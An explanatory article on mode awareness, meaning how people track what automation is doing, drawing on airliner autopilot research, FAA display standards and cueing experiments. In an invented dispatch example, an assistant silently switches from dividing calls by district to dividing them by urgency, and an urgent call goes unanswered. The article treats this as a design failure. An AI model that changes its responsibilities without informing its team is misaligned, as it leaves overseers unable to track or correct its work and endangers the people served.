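# Mode awareness in human-AI teams: keeping people informed when an automated assistant changes how work is divided

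## What it means for an assistant to change the division of work

Mode awareness is a person's knowledge of which mode an automated system is in, what the system does in that mode, and what it will do next. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early research concerned airliners whose automation could change mode without a command from the pilots. The same difficulty arises whenever an assistant decides during shared work which tasks to do itself and which to leave to people. Such an assistant can change the division of work without giving any sign, and people may not notice for some time that they are wrong about who is doing what.

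A mode is a state in which an automated system follows a particular set of behaviours, goals and task responsibilities. With cruise control on, for example, a car holds its speed when the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator, instead of slowing down. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes point out in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (2012) that designers usually intend modes to help. One label stands for many settings, so an operator who knows the label knows roughly what to expect.

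A mode error occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in and does something that would be right in a different mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. When automation does whole tasks by itself, the error can also be a failure to act, because the person leaves a job to the machine that it would do only in the mode they believe is active. An automation surprise occurs when the automation behaves in a way its operator did not expect. The surprise reveals the mismatch between the operator's belief and the actual mode, whereas a mode error can stay hidden much longer.

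*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to three sources: people misidentify the current mode, have difficulty understanding how the system behaves in it, or have difficulty predicting what comes next. A lamp labeled with the mode's name addresses only misidentification.

### Tasks, and the rule that assigns them

Task ownership means which person or machine is responsible for a task at a given moment. A handover is the transfer of a task between a person and the automation, in either direction. The allocation strategy is the rule an assistant uses to decide which tasks to take and which to leave to people. In many older systems the designers divided the work in advance, which Feigh and colleagues call static function allocation. If tasks can move while the system is in use, the allocation is dynamic.

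Even when the division of work stays the same, it can be unclear whose job a task is. Feigh and colleagues distinguish the agent that performs a task (assignment), the agent that answers for the outcome (responsibility), and the agent that may decide how the task is done or who does it (authority). These are often different agents. When a machine performs a task but a person still answers for the result, the person takes on the extra work of monitoring, communicating with, and coordinating with the machine. The agent with authority may also require a way of working that keeps the responsible agent from meeting its obligations. If the assignment changes without notice, someone can therefore be accountable for work without knowing who is performing it.

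An assistant can change the division of work by handing over a single task or by changing its allocation strategy, the rule it uses to assign tasks. If nobody notices that a task has been handed over, people will be wrong about who is doing it, but normally only until the task ends. A change of strategy amounts to a change of mode, because a mode includes a set of task responsibilities. It may not move any current task, so the day's work list may look the same, but people will have the wrong expectations about future tasks until somebody finds out about the new rule.

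### An invented example: six emergency calls

In this hypothetical case, Ana and Ben are emergency dispatchers who share incoming calls with an automated assistant in a city with three districts. Ana takes the North, Ben the South and the assistant the East. During a busy hour, the assistant starts dividing calls by urgency instead. It now takes minor calls from anywhere in the city and leaves every urgent call to the dispatchers, with Ana covering the East as well as the North. This is a silent change, one the system doesn't signal, so Ana and Ben keep to their original districts.

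| Call | District and urgency | Owner by district (old rule) | Owner by urgency (new rule) | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, urgent | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| 2 | North, minor | Ana | Assistant | **Ana and the assistant** |
| 3 | South, urgent | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| 4 | South, urgent | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| 5 | East, urgent | Assistant | Ana | **Nobody** |
| 6 | East, minor | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

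Call 2 gets two crews, which is a waste. Call 5 is urgent but gets none, because the assistant's rule assigns it to Ana and Ana thinks the assistant is responsible for it.

The fault is also hard to spot. Each of the three owns two calls under either rule, so a tally of their calls would look normal. The assistant answers call 6, as it would have done before, and Ana could reasonably take this as evidence that it is still looking after the East. Ben's calls are his under both rules, and he has made no mistake with them. But if a seventh call arrives, a minor one from the South, both Ben and the assistant will take it.

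An announcement signals that a change has happened or is about to happen, without giving the reason. When the assistant changes its strategy, the announcement has to include the new rule. A message that call 2 now belongs to the assistant and call 5 to Ana would correct both errors in the table, but Ben would still be wrong about the seventh call. A message that the assistant now divides calls by urgency, with Ana covering urgent calls from the East, would also correct his mistake about the seventh call.

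An explanation gives the reason for the change. Suppose the assistant switched because ten urgent calls were waiting. If Ana knows this, she can guess that the old division may come back when the queue shortens. She can also check the reason. If eight of the ten calls report the same motorway crash, the assistant has mistaken one incident for eight, and she has good grounds for overruling it. An announcement could list who owns every call without giving her any way to judge whether the switch was sensible.

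### Who starts the change, and what sets it off

The assistant in the example is adaptive automation because it initiates changes in the division of tasks itself. With adaptable automation, only the human changes the division. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, makes the same distinction in its glossary. Feigh and colleagues call both kinds "adaptive systems", which can confuse readers who move between their work and the report. The European aviation safety agency has a category for AI that can reallocate tasks.

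The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, an adaptive system used in US Air Force fighters, takes over flight control when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. The National Academies credit it with saving multiple lives but warn that it may increase the risk of complacency. This is one of the strongest cases for letting the machine start the change, because a pilot who could respond in time would not need the system.

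For slower work the choice is less obvious. People who change the division of work themselves know that it has changed and can prepare for it, and the National Academies cite research in which adaptable automation led to higher trust, better awareness of the situation and greater acceptance. The drawback is that managing the automation becomes another task, and people may be too busy to do it when they most need help. Gloria Calhoun's 2021 review, which the committee also cites, found that studies comparing the two approaches generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, but that there were few such studies. Other researchers recommend a mixture of the two approaches.

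Adaptable automation doesn't prevent silent changes in a team, either. If Ben presses the button to divide the calls by urgency and the system notifies nobody else, Ana still won't know that the division has changed.

What sets off an adaptation? Designers of adaptive automation most often use these triggers:

- workload, which the system estimates from the number of tasks in hand or from a model of the person
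- events in the task or its surroundings, such as the completion of one phase of a mission or the detection of a hostile radar
- the state of the operator, including fatigue, stress, falling performance, or signals from the body and brain

Feigh and colleagues add the state of the system, the time, and the place. Some experimental systems, for instance, alternated between manual and automatic control at set intervals.

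The choice of trigger affects how easily a person can see a change coming. Ana can anticipate a switch triggered by a growing queue of calls because she can see the queue. She has little chance of anticipating one triggered by an index of her mental workload computed from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, because the index isn't visible to her. A change triggered by her own overload also tends to come when she has the least attention to spare for noticing it.

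An adaptation also has to end at some point. Feigh and colleagues remark that earlier work concentrated on what should start an adaptation and paid less attention to how long it should last and what should end it. They point to aviation accidents in which an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly. In the dispatch room, an unannounced return to districts would cause the same kind of confusion as the unannounced switch away from them, and the confusion would be worst for a team that had just learned the urgency rule.

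One adaptation can also change several things at once. Feigh and colleagues describe the Communications Scheduler, an experimental system for soldiers. When it detects high workload, it takes over sorting incoming messages, changes the order in which they appear, and stops delivering them automatically, so the soldier has to fetch them. A soldier who notices only that messages have stopped arriving might conclude that nobody is sending any.

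### Finding out what people know

Mode awareness is part of situation awareness. The usual definition of situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Ana reaches the first level if she sees the light for call 5 blinking, the second if she understands that nobody has taken the call, and the third if she foresees that the next urgent call from the East will also go unanswered.

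Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, stress that the process runs down these levels as well as up, with higher levels directing what a person perceives. This matters a good deal for silent changes. Ana is confident that the East belongs to the assistant, so she has little reason to look at the East queue. The blinking light that would correct her is in that queue, which she has stopped checking.

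The National Academies' glossary defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require, and shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness where their needs overlap. Gao and colleagues favour a theory in which teammates need compatible understandings of the situation more than identical ones. On either view, Ben doesn't need the details of Ana's calls, but his understanding of who takes which calls does need to match Ana's and the assistant's.

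Researchers often measure situation awareness with a freeze probe. They pause a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the displays, and ask questions about the current situation. Then they restart the simulation and score the answers against the simulator's record. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Its questions cover all three levels of situation awareness and a wide range of topics, because people who know the topics in advance can focus on them and make their awareness look better than it is.

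Whether a freeze probe can detect a change of strategy depends on the questions. If an experimenter stopped the dispatch room after the sixth call, Ben could correctly say who owned calls 3 and 4, but he would be wrong about who would take the next minor call from the South. The experimenter would have to ask about the future, or directly about the rule, to reveal his mistake.

Freezing is also impossible in a real emergency. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute that doesn't interrupt the work. While participants performed a complex task and monitored automation, the researchers recorded EEG from 29 people and used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain with light, on 24.

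### What the assistant should make visible

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written at the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a model of transparency with three levels that correspond to Endsley's. An "agent" here is an autonomous robot or software system.

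- **Level 1, goals and actions.** The interface shows the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** It shows the reasoning behind those actions, along with the constraints that the agent takes into account.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes and uncertainty.** It shows what the agent predicts will happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the predictions are.

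Endsley's levels of awareness build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information, some of which a designer can leave out. For example, someone with seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues also did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since a good interface should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

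*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of the model. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Everyone worked with four versions of its display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. SAGAT-style questions measured what they knew. With all three levels, people understood the robot's reasoning better than with levels 1 and 2, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the sparser displays. Their reported workload did not rise. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further. The effect on understanding was modest, as the display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.061).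 Because the robot had its own job throughout, the experiment is better evidence about how people follow what an agent does than about whether they notice when it takes over or drops part of their own work.

More information is not always better. The same paper describes experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. People were less complacent about its advice when it gave some of its reasoning than when it gave only the recommendation. When it gave still more information, they were nearly as complacent as when it gave no reasoning.

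The 2014 model doesn't fully cover the division of work, because it concerns only what the agent reveals about itself. If the dispatch assistant displayed its current actions, the list would contain calls 2 and 6, and Ana could see from it that call 2 had two owners. Call 5 would be missing because the assistant is doing nothing about it, and she could easily overlook that. She would need a display of the whole team's work. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues drew on earlier work by Joseph Lyons to extend the model to the team. In their version, the agent should also convey which tasks are the human's, which are its own, and which need both.

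The National Academies committee similarly wrote that as automation becomes part of a team, people increasingly need to see the team's goals and plans, each member's tasks and the distribution of functions, all of which can change as the work proceeds. A fixed chart of responsibilities is therefore not enough if the assistant can change those responsibilities during a shift.

The committee also separated display transparency, which shows people the system's actions in real time, from explainability, which gives them the reasons for those actions afterwards. It judged that people in fast, pressured work will rely mainly on the display to make decisions, and that explanations will mostly improve their understanding for next time. Some researchers want more emphasis on real-time displays, because people's understanding of a system that learns will keep going out of date. Others argue that people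 under pressure have no attention left for such displays, and would put the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

The dispatch assistant switched between two rules that somebody had written down, so a designer could at least attach a signal to the switch. Learning systems also make the problem harder because they can change their logic and strategies in ways that may be unpredictable, and it's much harder to say when an old way of dividing the work has become a new one. The committee listed what people need to know when functions move between team members as a question for further research.

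## Airline cockpits: modes that change without a command

In a "glass cockpit" airliner, screens replace many of the dials and a flight management system can fly most of the route. In a 1993 report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods studied how pilots of one such airliner, the Boeing 737-300, kept track of what this system was doing. The report combines a survey, observations of training, a simulator study and an essay on mode awareness.

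### How the flight management system shares the flying

Pilots instruct the flight management system through two devices. They dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into the mode control panel and press a button to select the mode that will achieve it. They type a whole flight path into the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, and the system then works through the path's targets in order.

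Separate modes govern pitch, roll and thrust, so several are active at once. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* therefore describes the status of a complex machine as a vector that lists each subsystem's active mode. In *Autoflight Audit*, Rosenkrans (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

The active mode also determines how the pilot and the automation divide the work. During takeoff in the 737-300, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, it will push them forward again if a pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots, it changes mode without a command from anyone and leaves the levers where they are, and from then on the pilot controls them.

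Some mode changes follow a pilot's command. Others, which pilots call "uncommanded", occur when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a chosen altitude, or when the system steps in to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The cockpit displays these changes too. Each active mode has an annunciation, a short text label on the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. When the mode changes, so does the label, but a pilot who misses the new label may not know that the mode has changed.

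### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. They asked pilots how much they agreed with two statements from an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher. Among pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before the 737-300, 72 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42 percent of those who had. Of all respondents, 45 percent agreed that the system had modes and features they didn't understand.

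Twenty-eight of the incident reports collected in the survey concerned uncommanded mode changes, most often a switch from vertical speed mode to level change mode. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot has chosen. If that rate is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to level change mode, which restores a safe speed but no longer holds the chosen rate. The climb or descent can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls.

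Sometimes crews were surprised because the automation did not act when they expected it to. One crew had programmed a descent, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier held them at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they hadn't updated the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The system then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

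Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report had more reason to reply. The reports therefore show what kinds of surprise occur, but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

The researchers watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. In the early sessions, some crews had trouble keeping track of who was in charge and which targets were active. Uncommanded mode changes still caused difficulty in the later sessions. For example, when the aircraft levels off, the system switches to a mode that holds the altitude, and it stays in that mode until the pilot engages a climb mode again, even if the pilot dials in a higher altitude.

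### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

For the simulator study, Sarter and Woods built a scenario out of the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were just finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what happened and introduced failures.

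Some probes were events the pilot had to handle, such as a changed clearance or a lost radio signal. Others were questions the researchers asked during quiet stretches, without stopping the simulation. The probes of mode awareness covered who or what was in charge, which targets were active and what the system would do next.

| Probe | What the pilot needed to know | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|---|
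| Abandon the takeoff at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the levers forward again | 16 of 20 |
| Predict the thrust labels during takeoff | One label shows the autothrottle in charge, and the next shows that the pilot can move the levers | 15 of 20 |
| Say when the go-around mode, for breaking off a landing, becomes available | Below 2,000 feet, with the autothrottle armed | 15 of 20 |
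| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | Three methods work | 17 of 20 could not name all three, and 7 of them knew none |
| Say what follows too steep a climb in vertical speed mode | The system switches to level change mode | 11 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in its two kinds of programmed descent | The method differs between the two | 11 of 20 for one kind, 12 of 20 for the other |
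| Explain the effect of losing the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent | The effect differs above and below 1,500 feet | 46 percent above, 85 percent below |

The pilots did much better on the routine tasks, such as changing the route and building a holding pattern. Fewer than six had trouble with any of them.

The abandoned takeoff is the clearest example of pilots mistaking which tasks were theirs. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake. They thought they controlled the levers, but at that speed the autothrottle still did. Three of the sixteen noticed that they had left out the autothrottle when the researchers asked directly about it. One of the four pilots who answered correctly did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

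Of the probes, the lost glideslope came closest to testing whether pilots notice a change. The simulator signalled the failure by removing symbols from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, though they were looking straight at the instrument. The researchers did not time the delay precisely, but they concluded that removing something from the display is a poor way to signal a problem.

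Experience helped with some of the gaps. All six of the newly trained pilots were wrong about the steep climb in vertical speed mode, compared with five of the fourteen experienced ones. Five of the six also entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode to pursue it, but only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did. These pilots believed they had handed a task to the automation when they hadn't. Sarter and Woods suggest that they were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that they wanted the new target flown.

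Most of the counts in the table come from answers to questions, so they measure what pilots knew more than what they noticed. Sarter and Woods criticise freeze probes because a question tells the pilot what is relevant, and the same objection applies to their own questions. This makes the failures more telling, since these pilots had a hint and still could not answer, but some pilots who answered correctly might have missed the same thing in flight. All the pilots were volunteers who flew the same type of aircraft.

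### A turn that went too far

In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 submitted a report to NASA's confidential reporting system about an uncommanded mode change. Rosenkrans quotes enough of the report to follow the change from its trigger to its discovery.

1. The autopilot was turning the climbing aircraft to a heading of 325 degrees in heading select mode. In that mode it should stop the turn at the heading the pilot has dialled in.
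2. At about 300 degrees the aircraft hit turbulence from the wake of another aircraft. The roll mode changed to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot follows pressure on the control wheel and does not pursue the selected heading.
3. The roll label on the display should have changed at that moment. The selected heading would still have read 325, and the aircraft was still turning towards it. Neither pilot noticed the new mode.
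4. The aircraft reached 325 degrees and kept turning. The crew still believed that the autopilot would stop the turn.
5. An air traffic controller saw the error and gave them a corrective heading. They had gone about 70 degrees off course.

Between 300 and 325 degrees, the aircraft flew roughly as it would have in the old mode. The crew could not have detected the mistake by watching the turn, just as Ana in the dispatch room could not have learned of the new rule by watching the assistant handle call 6. Only the label distinguished the two modes while there was still time to prevent the error. After 325 degrees, the aircraft's behaviour also showed the change, but the crew weren't checking it closely enough to notice.

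### Wiener's three questions

Wiener observed that the questions pilots most often ask in glass cockpits are "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods used these questions to sort the difficulties they had found. Each question reflects a different way an unnoticed change damages a pilot's understanding.

Pilots can struggle to tell what the automation is doing because the feedback is weak and scattered. The mode labels are on one instrument, the route is on another, and some targets are on the mode control panel, while others are several pages deep in the control display unit. These sources can also disagree. If the panel is set to the cruise altitude, the aircraft will stay there even when the computer has a correctly programmed descent. On one aircraft, pilots enter the rate and the angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute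 looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. The active display mode determines which one the system will fly.

A mode change is hard to explain when nobody did anything to cause it. In simpler machines, a mode changed only after someone operated a control, so people learned to check the result of their own actions. That habit fails when a target, a safety limit or another crew member sets off the change. It can also fail when the pilot's own action has an unexpected side effect.

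Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. In their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At any other time this would have been an ordinary entry, but this close to the target it also switched the aircraft into a mode called open descent. The engines went to idle, and the system maintained the selected speed by descending steeply. The pilot had no reason to expect a mode change and so may not have looked for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

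Pilots predict what the automation will do next from their mental model, meaning their understanding of how the modes work and what makes them change. They are too busy to watch the mode labels all the time, so they look when they expect a change. Gaps in their mental model therefore lead to gaps in what they check, which is the top-down influence on perception that Gao and colleagues describe. For example, a pilot who doesn't know that a steep climb can end vertical speed mode has no reason to check the label during one.

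Pilots who miss the change don't learn that it happens, so their mental model stays incomplete and the problem continues. They can usually get by with a few familiar methods, so the gap may not matter for years. Some of the pilots in the simulator study were surprised by their own mistakes, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Three of the twenty could explain how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but still didn't use that knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff.

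The problem is worse because mode changes cluster in the climb and the descent, when pilots are also talking to controllers and watching for traffic. Wiener called this "clumsy automation" because it helps pilots most when they have little to do and requires the most work from them when they are busy.

### When the display cannot give the answer

Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher, approached mode problems by analysing the machine. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) illustrates the method with an incident in Degani's car. He had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp, he lifted his foot to slow down. The cruise control took over again just below 40, and the car lurched into an intersection,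 which was luckily empty.

Andre and Degani draw the car and driver as a finite state machine, a diagram of every state the system can be in and every event that moves it between states. The diagram has five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, and two of them explain the incident.

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | Position of the switch | What happens when the driver lifts off |
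|---|---|---|---|
| On, with no speed set | Driver | On | The car keeps slowing down |
| Engaged at 40 mph, with the driver overriding it | Driver | On | The car slows to 40, and the cruise control takes over |

The argument is easy to state in symbols. Let *D*(*s*) be what the controls and displays show in state *s*, and let *T*(*s*, *e*) be the state that follows when event *e* occurs. Suppose that two states look the same but lead to different results:

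*D*(*s*₁) = *D*(*s*₂), but *T*(*s*₁, *e*) ≠ *T*(*s*₂, *e*)

Then nobody can predict the next state from the display and the event alone. In the car, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two rows of the table, and *e* is the speed falling to 40. A driver who understood cruise control perfectly would still have to remember whether it was engaged. Andre and Degani deliberately rule memory out, because they hold that a display should show people the current state without requiring them to recall how they got there. This is a standard for design and doesn't imply that drivers never remember.

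Designers can apply the test before anyone uses the machine, and software can help. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that built a mathematical model of a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet and used a computer to explore its combinations of modes. Even a partial analysis revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode.

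Passing the test guarantees only that the information is on the display. In the 737-700, heading select and control wheel steering have different labels, so the crew could have read which mode they were in. To learn whether labels work in practice, researchers have to watch pilots use them.

### How often pilots miss the label

On many Boeing aircraft, a green box briefly appears around a mode label after it changes. Pilots still miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites. He also reports a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

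A pilot may not look at the label, may look without taking in the change, or may read the new label without knowing what it implies. Eye tracking can help separate these explanations. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study that Boeing ran with NASA and the University of Illinois. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew for an hour in a simulator while a tracker recorded where they looked. At three points the experimenters artificially changed a mode label, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice.

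The completed study found that pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the flight. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it, and that people can be aware of something they haven't looked at directly. A larger or brighter label would help a pilot who didn't look at it but would do little for one who read it without understanding it.

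A second pilot is supposed to catch what the first one misses, but both can end up looking less at the same instrument when the autopilot is on. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis tracked both pilots' eyes during manoeuvres before the final approach. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time looking at the attitude indicator fell from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds, and the monitoring pilot's fell from 58.5 to 39.8 seconds. Both looked more at the navigation display. Jarvis measured attention to the attitude indicator as a whole, but the mode labels are usually on it or next to it, so looking at it less probably makes a changed label easier to miss.

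Airlines have tried to solve the problem with procedures. Rosenkrans reports that the US airlines' trade association recommended that pilots scan the mode labels deliberately, and not only to confirm a selection, because so many mode changes happen without a pilot selecting anything. Other guidance is that crews should call out every mode change. This gets both pilots to register a new mode, but only if one of them has seen it.

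### What the rules require

In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its standard for autopilots and related systems, last amended in 1964. *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) covers alerting and basic annunciation, among other things. It applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so older aircraft could keep flying with older displays. A parallel proposal from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, was meant to keep European and American rules similar.

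*Part 25 Airworthiness Standards* requires the system to indicate its current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions. An armed mode is waiting for its conditions to be met, and a reversion is a fallback to a different mode, such as from vertical speed to level change. The position of a switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what someone selected and the system may have changed mode since then.

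The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) gives manufacturers more detailed guidance on how to comply:

- The display should show what the system is doing, what it will do next and which targets it is pursuing. Active and armed modes should have different positions and colours.
- When an armed mode becomes active, the label should attract attention for a short time, for instance with a box that flashes for ten seconds.
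- The display need not announce changes that make no difference to the pilot, such as the step from capturing a radio beam to tracking it.
- If a mode fails to engage or arm when the pilot selects it, this should be apparent.
- Designers should reserve sound for special cases.

These recommendations address Wiener's first and third questions fairly well but give less guidance on explaining why a mode changed. One exception is that if automatic thrust engages by itself to prevent an unsafe speed, the reason should be obvious to the crew. The guidance also reflects the lesson of the vanished glideslope symbols. When a pilot switches off the flight director, which draws steering cues on the display, the missing cues are not enough to show that it is off, because they can disappear for other reasons.

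In *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which is still listed as active, the FAA acknowledges that mode annunciation alone may be too unclear or too easy to overlook, especially under high workload. It asks designers to consider what would happen if the crew missed a change, and to add an alert if the consequences are serious enough. For some situations it recommends a warning before the event, which engineers call "bark before bite". If ice is making it hard for the autopilot to hold a wing level, for example, the autopilot should alert the crew before it reaches its limit and disconnects.

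### Signals that pilots don't have to look for

A text label works only if the pilot looks at it, and pilots look mainly when they expect a change. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two simulator studies of signals that pilots don't have to look at directly. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and had to detect uncommanded mode changes while doing other tasks. Some had only the standard labels. Others had a more conspicuous label or a strip of light along the bottom of the screens, both designed to be noticed in peripheral vision. Another group wore small vibrating devices on the wrist, with or without the standard labels.

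Both the visual cues and the vibration improved detection significantly, and neither made the pilots worse at flying or at spotting other traffic. Vibration worked better, and under the heaviest workload, pilots detected nearly every change they felt on the wrist, while those with the visual cues still missed a considerable number. A later experiment suggested that one reason is that a cue at the edge of vision is harder to notice against a moving background of similar colours, such as a modern cockpit display.

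The signals also distinguished two kinds of mode change, using different colours in the visual cues and vibration on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 with vibration. Telling two kinds of change apart is much easier than identifying one of 25 modes, and a vibration doesn't explain why the mode changed. But it can prompt a pilot to look at the mode label at the right moment, which a gap in the pilot's mental model would otherwise prevent. Sounds and icons can do the same outside the cockpit.

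Another approach is to give pilots fewer changes to follow. Sarter and Woods recommended reducing the number and complexity of modes, but acknowledged that customers' demands and the pursuit of efficiency push designers the other way. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing researchers later presented a concept with only seven modes for the entire flight. Its labels would describe the flight path directly, with words such as "climb" or "left turn", so pilots would not have to memorise rules for each mode.

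### Whether the problem persists

Pilots and designers have known about uncommanded mode changes for more than thirty years, and researchers still consider them an unsolved problem. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) says that people still struggle to supervise automation and to take over from it in time. Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, cites a 2024 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods on automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong". Barshi argues that since designers can't rule out every error, they should at least make sure that powerful automation is not silent.

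This is an expert's judgement, and it doesn't establish whether mode confusion has become more or less common per flight. Better displays and training may have reduced it. Barshi wants systems to go beyond labelling the current mode and indicate when a transition is coming, and when the conditions for an expected transition are missing. With the second kind of warning, the crew waiting at 29,000 feet could have learned why their descent had not begun.

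## Sounds and icons that announce a change of control: a remote mine-disposal experiment

The simplest remedy for a silent change of control is to add a sound or an icon. In *Investigation of multi-modal interface features for adaptive automation of a human-robot system*, Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar (2006) tested how much this helps by comparing announced and unannounced changes in a task where a person and a computer took turns controlling the same robot.

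### Taking turns with an underwater robot

Thirty-two participants used a simulated underwater robot to dispose of mines. Control of the robot passed between the participant and the computer on a fixed schedule, so the participants did not decide when to take over or let go. The researchers compared four ways of marking a change:

- an icon on the screen
- an earcon, a short sound that stands for a message as an icon does in pictures
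- the icon and the earcon together
- no cue

The fixed schedule makes it easier to separate the effect of the cues from the effect of participants' skill. If the system had handed over control whenever a participant struggled, weaker participants would have faced more changes. However, the results may not apply to an assistant that reacts to a person's workload.

The researchers measured participants' task performance, awareness of the system's state, and reported workload. Participants performed better with cues than without, and reported no extra workload from them. The combined cue supported awareness best. According to *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (2021), it also significantly reduced task completion time.

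According to multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate supplies of attention, so using two senses might work better than using one. A sound would therefore compete less than an icon with a task that already occupies the eyes. *Auditory Cueing Effects on Human Performance with an Adaptive System* applied the theory to a similar mine-disposal task in virtual reality and added spoken cues to the comparison of icons and earcons. Speech is appealing here because a voice can name who has control, whereas people have to learn what an earcon means.

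The theory doesn't imply that every added cue helps. The 2021 paper also cites a study by Benz and Nitsch in which combining three types of cue made performance worse.

### Why an announcement is not enough

The cues did not remove the cost of changing hands. Participants still lost some awareness for a time after each change.

This makes sense given what a participant needs to know when control returns to her. She learns from the icon and sound that she now steers the robot, but she also needs to know where it is, which way it is facing, how far the computer has got with the task and what has to happen next. She would have picked up most of this if she had been steering. She had less reason to follow the details while the computer was in control, so she now has to collect them while the robot waits or drifts. The announcement can correct her mode awareness at once, but the rest of her situation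 awareness takes longer to rebuild.

In the dispatch room, likewise, a message that Ana now covers urgent calls from the East would stop her from ignoring call 5, but she would still have to find out who was calling, what had happened and which ambulances were free. To shorten this delay, a designer could show her a summary of the task with the announcement, or announce the change early enough for her to catch up before it took effect.

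The cues in the experiment also gave no reasons for the changes of control. This matters less when changes follow a fixed timetable, as they did here, than it would with an assistant that uses some judgement.

Full automation, with the human only monitoring, outperformed adaptive automation, in which control changed hands. If a computer can do the whole job well, each handover interrupts it and leaves a person catching up. The usual argument for sharing the work is that it keeps people involved enough to step in when the automation fails. Good performance by a computer that is working properly is weak evidence against that argument, because the benefit would appear only when something went wrong.

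### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

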